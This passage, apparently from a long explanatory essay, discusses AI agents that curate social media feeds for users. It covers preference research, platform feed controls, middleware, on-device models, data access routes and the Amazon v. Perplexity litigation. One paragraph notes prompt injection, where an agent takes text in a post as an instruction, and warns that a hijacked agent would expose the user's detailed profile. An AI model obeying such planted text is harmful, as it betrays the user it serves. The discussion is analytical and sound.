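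Overall, users rated the engagement-ranked tweets only slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones, and the algorithm's choices were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. This supports Marta's wish to be rid of party politics, but not a general claim that people dislike what engagement ranking gives them.

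Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, came closer to measuring regret because they also questioned people after they had read something. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained models to predict both answers, then gave 6,488 new participants one recommendation each. Some got the article they were predicted to "actually" want most, others got the one they were predicted to "ideally" want most, and a control group got a random one. For example, the "ideal" model was more likely to pick personal finance tips, and the "actual" model was more likely to pick a paternity scandal.

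Among the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed, 52% of those offered the "actual" pick chose to read it, compared with 40% of those offered the "ideal" pick. Readers of the "actual" pick also enjoyed it more (4.0 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale). But readers of the "ideal" pick felt better off for having read it (3.9 against 3.2) and thought their time better spent (4.3 against 3.9). They were also slightly more inclined to use the service again.

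The people who read the scandal article did not strongly regret it, since 3.9 is almost the middle of the scale. But people's answers about their ideals did predict something about how they would feel afterwards, which is evidence that what people say can reflect their considered preferences better than what they click. The experiment covered only one article in one sitting, however. The models also inferred people's ideals from behaviour, based on whether participants were inclined to read other articles now or save them for later. Some actions, such as saving an article, can therefore reveal preferences that others, such as replying, hide.

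### Whether people can say what they want

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, in which participants set weights on the same kind of basic values and software re-ranked their feeds to match. The resulting feeds reflected the values participants wanted and differed substantially from engagement-driven feeds.

These participants had a list of values in front of them. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) discusses users who know only that something about their feed feels off. Controls are useless to them if they don't know what to change, though an interview like Popowski and colleagues' can help some of them find out.

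People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop of 18 specialists, with seven large platforms represented. Several of them had found that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" drew significantly different answers. They learned little from asking whether a post was "worth your time", because so many posts pass that test. If Marta's agent asked her these three questions about the quarrel over the minister, her truthful answers could differ.

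Users may be satisfied even when an agent hasn't understood their wishes. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) cites a 2018 experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which having controls made people more satisfied, even though the controls had random effects. Studies that measure only whether users feel in control can't rule this out. People can explain a good deal of what they want, especially with help, but their first attempt is rough.

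### A mirror of the present self

A feed that follows Marta's instructions perfectly still reflects what she knew, liked and disliked on the day she wrote them. It could therefore be politically one-sided, judging from data collected by Milli and colleagues. They re-sorted each participant's roughly 20 tweets by what the participant had asked to see and kept the top 10. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It showed less hostility toward the reader's own side but about as much toward the other side.

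Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built on people's values could become "value echo chambers". He also guessed that many people would ask for a diverse feed if they thought about it, and several of Pilot's users did. A feed based on clicks also reflects who the user is now, but it has no written instructions that the user can reread.

The narrowing in Milli and colleagues' feed also came partly from a design choice. Users could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent", so many tweets tied, and the researchers broke the ties at random. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and exposure to users' own side did not increase. Stated wishes rarely determine the whole order of a feed, so an agent can often add variety without going against them. The pool of 20 tweets was also small and may have contained few civil posts from the other side.

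### Few people touch the controls

An agent that follows stated wishes is of little use to people who don't state any. Most platforms at the workshop reported that at most a few percent of users touched any ranking control other than following accounts. Cunningham and colleagues also cite 2022 research estimating that between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had opted out of the ranked feed. In the Bonsai trial, even volunteers found it tiring to maintain a feed.

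Leaving a setting unchanged doesn't show that a user is content with it, because the choice can depend heavily on the default. According to internal Meta figures from 2021, 0.72% of users hid the number of likes on posts when they had to opt in, but 35% left it hidden when that was the default. If the two groups were alike, about a third of users would have kept whichever setting they were given.

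Design can also wear people down. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court found that Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to a feed based on profiling after they had chosen one that wasn't. The judges held that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue", according to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026). Fabbri leaves open whether people would use a setting for turning off profiling if it worked properly.

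*Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) found in court documents that often fewer than 2% of minors used safety tools such as screen-time limits and break reminders. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use its optional breaks. TikTok's leadership initially required that new screen-time tools cut usage by no more than 5%, so the company had little reason to make them effective.

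Better prompting raised the use of controls as much as tenfold on one platform. Some workshop participants hoped language models would help by letting people write what they want, while others doubted that people who don't use buttons would write instructions. People who install a curation agent have at least shown that they want some control. But most of them will probably write a few instructions once and leave them unchanged, so the agent's defaults will shape much of what they see, and the instructions will go out of date. Pilot's "preference debt" is the same problem on a smaller scale.

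### Asking again a few days later

Forethought's research note *Design Sketches* (January 2026) proposes asking users, a few days after they see posts, which ones were worthwhile. The recommender would combine these ratings with other evidence: what users are naturally drawn to, which posts led to something good, when users would rather have been doing something else, and occasional longer interviews. Users could also ask for what they want at the moment, such as something light but not mindless. The mix is meant to keep the system from pursuing any single measure too far.

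Some results from platforms support waiting before judging a change to a feed. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active.

Forethought has not tested its proposal and acknowledges several difficulties. Ratings may be hard to collect, people may misjudge in retrospect what was useful to them, and a good system may need a great deal of data that only a good system could gather. Forethought suggests making the questions less annoying, starting with people who badly want such a product, and using a few thorough interviews to train models that predict the rest from signals that are easier to collect.

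The prediction step looks like the weak point. If Marta sees 60 posts a day and her agent asks about three of them, it has to predict her ratings for the other 95%. One platform at the workshop reported that its models' predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, where 1 would be perfect. A language model that reads the posts might do better, but that needs testing. Marta also can't rate posts the agent never showed her, such as the forgery warning, and collecting more ratings from her feed wouldn't fix that. The agent would have to include a few posts from outside her instructions and ask about those too.

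For now, delayed ratings are better used to question a stated wish than to replace it. If Marta says three times that her sister's prize draws were a waste of time, the agent can ask her to approve an exception. An agent that silently acted on its own estimate of her considered preferences would be harder to correct, because nobody can observe those preferences to check the estimate.

### Hard cases

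In March, Marta bans election news because the campaign is wearing her out, but in May she has to vote. Taken literally, her rule hides the registration deadline, the location of her polling station and the candidates' proposals. She probably meant to block only the daily quarrelling, but the agent can't be sure. Before the deadline, it could ask her in one line whether she wants the dates and a short summary of the candidates. Answering would take her a few seconds, and she can't recover a missed vote. If she says she wants nothing, the agent should obey and not ask again the next day.

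The case of a friend is harder because even asking the user whether she wants to see a post can hurt. Marta mutes everything about cancer after her father's death. A year later, a close friend posts that she has been diagnosed with it and asks whether anyone can drive her to treatment. Marta set the rule to avoid coming across the subject in strangers' posts, and she never considered a request from someone she loves. The agent could tell her that this friend has asked for help with a subject she muted, and let her decide whether to open the post. The notice will itself tell her roughly what has happened, but it is still better than silence, provided that the agent sends such notices only for requests from people close to her. Sending one every time an acquaintance mentioned the illness would undo the mute.

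Tomas, an invented colleague of Marta's, asks for the angriest posts about the owners of his football club. He reads them every evening, replies to many, and says a week later that he enjoyed them. His request, his clicks and his delayed ratings all agree. Nothing suggests that he lacks information or self-control, so an agent that softened his feed would be imposing somebody else's taste. Other people may have grounds to object if he joins in abusing the owners, but that wouldn't show that he doesn't really want the feed. Forethought accepts that people can endorse choices that are bad for the world, but still leans toward helping them choose by their own standards.

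The answer changes if Tomas asks for outrage at midnight and complains about it every morning. He then has two stated wishes, and the agent can't satisfy both. It could point out the conflict in the morning and offer a rule for the night, such as a limit of ten posts. If he accepts and then demands an eleventh post at midnight, his earlier agreement gives the agent a reason to hold him to the limit.

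## Who holds the controls: the platform, a third party or the user

Tomas's limit of ten posts at midnight works only if whoever runs the filter is willing to enforce it. A platform that earns money by showing him more posts has a reason not to. The same instruction can therefore have different effects depending on who runs the filter. The three main arrangements are control by the platform, by a third party or by the user.

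With a platform-run control, the user types a request or changes a setting, and the platform's ranking system takes it into account. With middleware, a third party ranks or filters the platform's content for users who choose its service. With a user-side agent, the user picks software that uses her own accounts and data, across as many services as she likes. She may run it on her own phone or computer, or pay a company to run it for her.

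| | Platform-run control | Middleware | User-side agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What data the filter sees | What the user does on the company's own services | The posts the platform passes on, plus what the user tells the provider | Whatever the user can open or download, from any service |
| What it can change | As much of the feed as the company allows | The order and visibility of that platform's posts | What the user sees through the agent, but not the feed in the platform's app |
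| Who pays | The platform, mostly from advertising | Unsettled: users, platforms or donors | The user, through fees or hardware |
| Who can switch it off | The platform | The user, the provider, or a platform that stops supplying posts | The user, a platform that blocks access, or a company that hosts the model |
| Who answers for errors | The platform, largely on its own terms | The provider, which may blame the platform for missing data | Mostly the user, who chose the software and wrote the instructions |

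Suppose the wholesaler's shortage notice never reaches Marta. If the platform runs the filter, she can't tell whether it misread her request, ranked the notice too low or never considered it. If a middleware provider runs it, the provider might investigate, and she can leave if it doesn't, but the provider and the platform can each blame the other. If she runs her own agent, she may be able to check a log to see what happened, but she may have nobody to complain to.

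### What the platforms offer

Meta introduced "Dear Algo" on Threads, its text-based social network, in February 2026. A user starts a public post with those two words and states what they want to see more or less of, and their feed changes for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Anyone who reposts the request gets the same change. Because the post is public, Marta would have to reveal her interest in antibiotic shortages to the suppliers she negotiates with. "Your Algo", which Meta added in June, keeps requests private and lets the user choose whether they last one, three or seven days, according to Meta's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026).

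A short-lived request suits a basketball game or a television series that the user hasn't finished. Marta's need is ongoing, so she would have to renew even a seven-day request 52 times a year. Meta may also reject her request. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, gives two main reasons for rejection: the user wants more of something Threads doesn't allow or recommend, or Threads has too little content on the subject. The second could easily apply to medicine shortages. When a participant asked Bonsai for posts by people nearby, it built a feed without the data it needed. A refusal is more useful to Marta than a feed like that. Threads also labels the posts it shows because of a request.

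Meta still controls which posts are eligible and how the ranking signals are weighted. According to Meta's *Instagram Threads Feed AI system*, the ranking starts with all posts by accounts the user follows and some public posts, provided they comply with Meta's quality and integrity rules, and places those it predicts the user will value most near the top. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that Meta did not disclose how much a Dear Algo request counts against other signals or how the system handles conflicting requests. Hayes said that engaging with many of the requested posts should teach the main algorithm to keep showing them, so a three-day request can have a lasting effect even if the user wanted only a temporary change.

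The company can also change the ranking for everybody. In October 2026 Threads began to favour accounts that users follow, according to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24. Many users were delighted to see more of the people they liked and fewer apparent bots. Some attributed the improvement to a cyberattack on the Russian technology company Yandex, until Meta explained the change. Anyone with a request running at the time would have had trouble telling its effect from that of Meta's change.

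Facebook added plain-language controls on 13 October 2026. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that users can add topics to the list of interests the system has inferred, remove topics from it, or type a request into a chatbot. The controls cover the main feed and Reels, Facebook's short videos. After someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked. This could help with a problem seen in Pilot, whose buttons recorded a dislike without the reason for it. *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026) reports Meta's promise that recommendations will adapt within the same session. A listed interest seems to stay until the user or the system removes it, whereas a request on Threads lapses. Meta had already brought the feature to Instagram, first for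 Reels in December 2025 and then more widely in June 2026.

PPC Land's *YouTube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt* describes a separate YouTube feed, opened with a button labelled "Your custom feed" next to Home. Users can ask for something like guided meditations under ten minutes and get a list that keeps refreshing. They can save the feed and edit the prompt later, for as long as YouTube offers the feature. According to heise's *YouTube*, they must be logged in and have an active viewing history because the feed also takes past viewing into account, so people who turned their history off to avoid tracking can't use it. In August 2026 YouTube's help page still described the feature as experimental and limited it to English in the United States.

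X has given users less control over their feeds than its owner, Elon Musk, promised. Social Media Today reported that Musk said in 2025 that users would be able to adjust their feeds "just by asking Grok", the chatbot made by his company xAI, by December at the latest. In April 2026, X let paying subscribers with iPhones add Grok-powered timelines on more than 75 topics, and began to let users snooze subjects such as politics in the main feed, according to MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* (2026).

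In June, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, showed a prototype in which Grok turned a prompt into sliders for each topic's share of the feed. The sliders would let users set the kind of whole-feed condition that Pilot couldn't handle. But Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026) reports that Bier doubted people could express their preferences through such controls. By September Grok could read a user's timeline through a connected X account, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026), but reading a timeline doesn't in itself change how X ranks it.

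These controls cost most users nothing, and the platform already has an index of all its posts, which an outside agent would struggle to build. They also suit the platform, since showing people what they are most likely to consume raises engagement, as Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* notes. A platform therefore has a stronger reason to honour a request for more basketball than a request for a shorter feed. TikTok's leadership faced the same conflict over its screen-time tools. Feed settings also don't cover everything. The controls listed in Meta's *User Control*, for example, don't include those for advertising.

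### Middleware and its problems

In 2020, Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford University, and several colleagues proposed middleware, competing outside services that would take over the choice of posts from the platforms. He defended the idea the following year in *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy*. The group worried that a few companies had too much influence over what citizens see. They thought that breaking up those companies might only let another giant grow in their place, and that letting a government decide what people see would also be dangerous. Middleware would leave the platforms whole. A pharmacists' association, for example, could offer a filter that Marta could choose for her feed. The filter would only label posts in a modest version of the proposal, but would take over the ranking in a stronger one.

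Daphne Keller, a Stanford lawyer who studies platform regulation, found the idea attractive but raised several practical problems in *Making Middleware Work* (2021). One is privacy, especially that of the user's friends. If Marta lets a filter read her Facebook feed, it also reads the photos that her sister shares only with friends, and her sister never agreed to that. Facebook has made this mistake before, when about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz. By Facebook's estimate, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica may have obtained data on up to 87 million users as a result, mostly friends of those who took the quiz. Requiring every friend's consent would protect them but weaken the filter. If 120 of Marta's 300 friends agreed, it could not read the private posts of the other 180.

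Keller's other main concern is money. A platform checks a rumour once for all its users, while ten middleware companies might each have to check it, and each would need staff who understand the languages its customers read. Somebody also has to pay to host the posts if the platform no longer controls the feed that earns the revenue. Fukuyama's group suggested that platforms could share revenue with middleware providers, but a platform has little reason to offer generous terms to a company that replaces part of its product.

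Language models weaken the cost objection because a small provider no longer needs a large staff to read posts, but judging every post separately for every user is still expensive. Providers could share judgements that hold for everyone, such as whether a post is spam, and pay only for the personal ones. The privacy objection is harder to answer. Restricting the filter to public posts avoids the problem and works well on Bluesky, where posts are public, but on Facebook it would leave out much of what people go there to see.

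According to Lazar and colleagues, middleware had largely stalled by 2025 because platforms would not share their records of user behaviour. The platforms cited data-protection law and competition. Keller's argument shows that the legal obstacle is real, though it is also a convenient excuse. A filter built on a language model depends less on those records, but it still needs access to the posts. MySky's popularity suggests that middleware can attract users when an open protocol provides that access.

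### Two services that blur the lines

Attie, the feed-building app that Bluesky announced in March 2026, resembles a platform-run control because Bluesky also runs the social network. But the open AT Protocol lets any developer read the same public posts. If Bluesky closed Attie or made it worse, Marta could take her three wishes to another feed builder and keep her account and the people she follows. A Threads user whose request Meta rejects can't take it to a competing service that ranks the same feed. The open protocol protects Attie's users more than any promise from Bluesky could, if good alternatives exist.

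Noscroll, which texts people digests, meets the definition of middleware because an outside company filters posts from X for its customers. Unlike the filters in Fukuyama's proposal, it doesn't need X to integrate it into the app, and it also covers other sites. This makes it more like a user-side agent that a company runs on the user's behalf. The company still learns what each customer wants to read about, and customers who open X still see posts as X ranks them.

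### The case for an agent outside the platforms

Lazar and colleagues argue for replacing conventional recommenders with ones built on language models, preferably outside the platforms, because conventional recommenders encourage four things that are objectionable in themselves. They don't claim that recommenders cause most of the abuse, falsehood and hostility online, since the evidence on that is mixed.

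Conventional recommenders depend on constant surveillance of users' behaviour. Hiding individual records doesn't fully solve this, because the company still learns about its users as a group and gains power over them. A language model reads the posts themselves, so the paper argues that users or regulators could forbid the tracking without making the ranking worse. That may be too optimistic, because likes and follows carry information about people's values. The agent also needs its own profile of the user. A sentence such as "hide posts about cancer, because my father died of it" can reveal more than a month of clicks, and the paper acknowledges that user control becomes more important as these profiles improve.

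Tracking also concentrates power. More users produce more data, which improves the ranking and attracts still more users, so a few owners end up directing the attention of billions. A language model, by contrast, gets its ability to rank posts mostly from its original training, so an agent with a hundred users could rank about as well as one with a hundred million. Training a leading model is still very expensive, but Lazar and colleagues expect free models, smaller copies of large models and cheaper computing to bring the cost within reach of small companies and individuals.

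Their third complaint is that platforms learn almost entirely from behaviour, and so mistake what users do for what they would want on reflection. Some values also can't be expressed by clicking. A user who wants public debate to help people govern themselves has no button for that, but could give it to a language model as a written instruction. Finally, recommenders weaken what the paper calls attentional agency, the ability to direct one's attention deliberately and for reasons. People who believe that an algorithm steers their opponents' attention may also attribute a disagreement to manipulation. An agent that explains its choices and accepts corrections would give users back some control over their attention.

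Facebook's new controls partly address the last two of the four complaints, because they use language models to interpret wishes that clicks don't show and let people correct the feed in words. They do nothing about the first two, since Meta still collects the data, supplies the posts and sets the weights. The paper predicts that platforms will adopt such partial solutions. The main reasons to leave the platforms are therefore surveillance and power, and someone who only wants a better feed might reasonably stay.

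### Four technical hurdles

Lazar and colleagues name four research problems and argue that none is likely to be fatal. One is how to find candidate posts without a central index, whose owner could have the same power that platforms have now. They reply that an index could do less than a platform does, because agents would take over ranking and other functions. The owner would then have less power, but could still leave posts out or raise prices.

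The second problem is efficiency, though the paper predicts that the cost of running language models will approach that of conventional recommenders within the lifetime of a new platform. The third is representing preferences reliably over months or years, which no one had yet shown language models could do. One suggestion is to treat some wishes as almost absolute and others as flexible. Marta's wish to see every shortage notice would be almost absolute, but the agent could override her dislike of party politics when a minister changes the import rules.

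The last obstacle is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in a post or message as an instruction. No system was immune in 2025, and a hijacked agent would hold a detailed profile of its user. The paper calls the threat serious but not clearly worse than the situation today. This is plausible for an agent that only ranks posts, because the worst it can do is show the wrong ones, but much less plausible for one that can also send email.

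An agent that gives users more control also gives them more work. Lazar and colleagues admit that this has no easy solution, and Bonsai's participants would probably agree. They also consider whether social media could become a "ghost town" if agents did the browsing. People form their tastes partly by seeing what others like and say. If Marta's agent brought her the pharmacist's joke in a digest, she might laugh but never reply, and the pharmacist would have less reason to post another. Lazar and colleagues treat this as a design question, and suggest that the agent could do the searching and send the user to the conversation when a person is worth talking to.

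### Fifteen people and their data

An agent that works for the user could also have more information about them than any platform does. Amazon knows that Marta bought running shoes, but not whether they were for her or her son, or what she watches on YouTube. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, argue that no platform will ever have all of this information and that only the user can bring it together. Companies guard their data from competitors, the law restricts combining it, people don't want it shared, and much of life leaves no digital record.

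In a paper published in May 2026, the team tested part of this argument with 15 people. Each person downloaded their records from several services, including Amazon, Google and X, and used agents built on Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running its models as agents. In the first task, the agent read a year of the person's activity and ranked a list of products. The list mixed what the person bought in the next three months with 40 products from related categories. The team repeated this for different dates, producing 351 cases.

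With Amazon data alone, the agent's top five products included at least one real purchase in 86.6% of cases (Hit@5). Adding the person's Google and YouTube activity raised this to 90.0%, or about 12 more cases out of 351. The share of all real purchases that appeared in the top five rose from 60.1% to 63.9%. These gains are statistically significant but small. They may also be less certain than they look, because the 351 cases came from only 15 people, whose habits repeat from one date to the next.

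The second task was recommending YouTube videos. The agent suggested ten videos in line with what each person already watched and ten that explored interests they had not shown on YouTube. Participants judged all the suggestions without knowing which data the agent had used. Adding data from Google Search, Amazon and X raised the share of familiar suggestions that people wanted to watch only slightly, from 61.5% to 64.6%. For new interests, the share rose from 45.3% to 58.3%. The gain for new interests matters more for curation, because a feed that follows Marta's instructions is weakest at finding things she never thought to request, such as the warning about forged medicine packs.

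Both tasks compared an agent that had more data with a similar agent that had less, and neither tested the agent against a platform's own recommender. The results therefore show that data from other services helps, but not that users can outdo Amazon or YouTube. In the video task, some of the extra data came from Google Search, which belongs to the same company as YouTube, and the published results don't separate its effect from that of data Google lacks.

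Wang, Lin and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. Companies might train a model together without exchanging raw data, a method called federated learning, but the team replies that market leaders have little reason to help competitors. A large company such as Google might also combine enough of its own services to make the user's help unnecessary. The team replies that even Google can't see what people do on Netflix or away from their screens. Finally, platforms know what millions of similar customers chose, which no individual can know. The team concedes that combining the platform's information with the user's would work best.

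The practical objections are more troublesome. Downloading the records takes many steps and yields huge files in different formats, and running a model over years of searches and purchases can be expensive. The team regards these obstacles as temporary and the barriers between platforms as lasting. This is persuasive about cost but less so about effort, because Marta would still have to decide what she wants from her files even if better software fetched them for her.

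### When one AI company sees everything

The most serious objection is that a user who brings all her data together may hand it all to somebody else. Amazon, Google and X each hold some of Marta's data. If her agent sends the combined record to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that company has a fuller picture of her than any platform had. Even in the experiment, where participants kept their raw files on their own machines and removed or disguised sensitive details, the text that Claude processed had to leave those machines because Claude runs on remote servers.

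Wang, Lin and colleagues answer that reliance on remote models is a passing stage and that agents should run mainly on the user's own device. In this setup, Marta downloads a model once. Her phone then fetches new posts and emails through her accounts, and the model compares them with her written wishes and stores the results, all on the phone. The company that made the model doesn't receive the posts or the wishes, and it doesn't charge for each use. It also can't switch off her copy unless the software has to check in with the company.

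This also answers much of Keller's objection about friends. Marta's sister has already chosen to let Marta's phone display her photos. If software on that phone sorts them and sends nothing elsewhere, no new company sees them. The sister might still object to a program that analysed her posts and built a file on her, so the agent should store no more about other people than it needs.

Marta's phone could sort the posts and emails that already reach her, but to find new material it would need a shortlist from somebody else's index. Suppose a post has 100 words, an email has 300, and a model on her phone reads 300 words a second. Her 400 posts and 120 emails come to 76,000 words, which the model would read in a little over four minutes. Searching 100,000 new posts for shortage notices would take it more than nine hours. If the phone searched somebody else's index for "antibiotic shortage" instead,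 the owner of the index would learn what she was looking for.

Models small enough to run on a phone are also weaker than the best remote ones, though the gap narrows over time. In July 2025, Lazar and colleagues thought it plausible that the strongest models then available would run on personal devices within two years. For tasks that still demand more computing power than the device has, Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest confidential computing, in which a server processes data in a sealed part of its hardware that the server's operator can't read. The user's device can check cryptographically which program is running there before it sends any data. Marta would then have to trust the chip's maker and whoever inspected the program, which is better than trusting a company that can read everything.

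Platforms can still collect data about Marta when the agent processes her feeds on her phone. X, for example, can record which posts the phone requests, even if it never learns which ones the agent showed her. X can also refuse to send the posts, and then the agent can't sort them.

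## Whether a platform can shut the agent out

How easily a platform can refuse to hand over posts depends on how Marta's agent gets them.

| Route | What the agent can read | What it can change | How a platform can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open protocol | All mail, episodes or invitations sent to the user, and public posts on Bluesky | Order, folders, replies | With difficulty, mainly by abandoning the standard |
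| Official interface | Whatever the platform offers and the user approves | Whatever the permissions cover | Cancel the permission, raise the price or close the interface |
| Browser extension | Whatever the web page loads | How the page looks on that computer | Change the page's code or threaten the developer |
| Agent operating the browser or app | Whatever the user could see | Whatever the user could do by clicking | Detect the agent, block it or suspend the account |
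| Data export | Mostly records of the user's own past activity | Nothing on the platform | Deliver the files slowly or in awkward formats |

### The five routes

Email runs on open protocols, so any mail program can sign in to Marta's account, fetch her messages and move them between folders. A podcast publisher puts a file listing its episodes at a public address, where any app can read it. Meeting invitations travel as calendar files in a common format, so an agent can check the time against her diary and reply. Bluesky's AT Protocol gives apps similar access to public posts, which helps explain why Bonsai and Pilot use Bluesky. Companies and publishers can still limit access. Google requires a security review for many outside apps that read Gmail through its own interface, and a podcaster can choose to publish only in one company's app.

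With an official interface, the platform writes a list of permissions, the user approves it, and the platform issues a digital key that covers only those permissions. The platform can cancel the key. Wang, Lin and colleagues point out that Facebook moved from open access to tightly controlled tiers as the competitive value of its data became clear. Cutting off a rival can bring an antitrust claim. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Fails to Fend Off Social Networking Services Monopoly Claim* (2026) reports that a judge let the startup Phhhoto pursue its case against Meta, partly for ending its access to an Instagram interface for finding friends. The judge did not decide whether Meta broke the law.

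A browser extension changes a web page after the page reaches the user's computer, so it can remove or reorder posts without the platform's help. It stops working when the platform rewrites the page in a way the extension doesn't recognise, and it can't alter the platform's phone app.

An agent can instead operate the browser as Marta would, by looking at the screen and clicking. If each screen holds four posts, it needs 100 screens to get through her 400. Lazar and colleagues think such agents could follow a user's friends across Bluesky, Threads, LinkedIn and Mastodon even where platforms restrict their official interfaces. Marta would then have less reason to stay on a platform just because her friends are there, but only if the platforms allowed the agents or failed to block them.

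Amazon has tried several ways of keeping AI agents out. In its robots.txt file, a public notice of which pages automated visitors should avoid, it told some of OpenAI's bots to stay away. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file isn't legally binding and bots can ignore it. In August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant. According to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that got past the barrier.

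Data exports are harder for a platform to refuse, but they are the least useful for daily filtering. Google, Amazon, Apple, X and Meta all let users download their records, and an agent can learn Marta's tastes from them. But the files only cover her past activity, so they won't include a new shortage notice.

No single company controls email or podcasts, so outside filters have worked on email since the Information Lens in the 1980s, and a podcast listener can change apps without losing most shows. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and many messaging apps, one company stores the posts or messages, runs the app and decides which other software may connect. Marta's agent can reliably reach her 120 emails, but it can reach most of her 400 posts only if the platforms allow it or fail to stop it.

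### Encrypted messages

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device and unscrambles it only on the recipient's. WhatsApp and Signal use it, so neither company can read a message in transit or pass its text to an outside filter. Marta's agent has to read the message on her own device, after the app has unscrambled it.

Phones make it difficult for an agent to filter messages in other apps because they keep each app's data separate. An Android user can let an agent read notifications, which often contain the start of a message, while Apple gives iPhone apps no general permission to do this. On a computer, a browser extension can read the web version of WhatsApp. Neither method lets the agent reorder the chats in the phone app.

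App makers can also limit what an agent can read from the screen. In 2025 Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default so that Recall, a Microsoft feature that regularly captures the screen, could not record people's chats. The block protects privacy, but it also stops an assistant the user has chosen from capturing her chats, unless she turns the setting off.

The sender of an encrypted message also has an interest in how the agent handles it. Suppose Marta's sister sends one about her own health. A model on Marta's phone could mark it as urgent without sending it to another company. If the sister had set the message to disappear after a day, the agent should not keep a summary any longer than that. A curation agent can therefore work with encrypted messages, but encryption is a strong reason to run it on the device.

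### Amazon against Perplexity

The leading American case is about shopping, but it also matters for feeds because it depends on who is entering the website when an agent works inside a user's account. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out while the case continued.

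An older case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), favoured Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even when users have consented to that access, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

The same court nevertheless lifted the order against Perplexity on 4 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the reasoning. The browser on the user's computer fetches a page from Amazon, and the assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back an instruction, which the assistant carries out in the browser. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, the judges found that the user "accesses" Amazon with the assistant's help. The statute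 concerns access by a person, and the judges treated the assistant as a tool. They also noted that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability, and courts resolve doubts about criminal statutes in favour of the accused.

On this reasoning, an agent's legal position depends heavily on where it runs. If Marta's agent reads Facebook in the browser on her laptop, its maker can argue that she is visiting the site herself. If a company signs in to her account from its own servers, its position looks more like that of Power Ventures. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools use.

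The decision is narrow. It interprets one word, "access", for one product, and the judges said they were not setting up "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the ruling but warns that Perplexity may still lose on other grounds. In comments on the post, the law professor Eric Goldman points to a footnote that leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Goldman also raises the possibility that, if users are the ones entering the site, Amazon might have claims against them instead of Perplexity.

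Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that now relies on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The ruling depended on a technical description of Comet, so correcting that description could matter.

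The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent. Users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent couldn't see passwords or payment methods. The August ruling did not prevent the block, because it limits what Amazon can win under anti-hacking law but does not give agents a right of access.

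### Zuckerman against Meta

Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to release Unfollow Everything 2.0, a browser extension that would automatically unfollow a Facebook user's friends, groups and pages. This would effectively switch off the feed, and the user could then refollow only the people whose posts they wanted. Zuckerman held back because Meta had threatened the developer of a similar earlier tool. In May 2024 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University sued Meta on his behalf.

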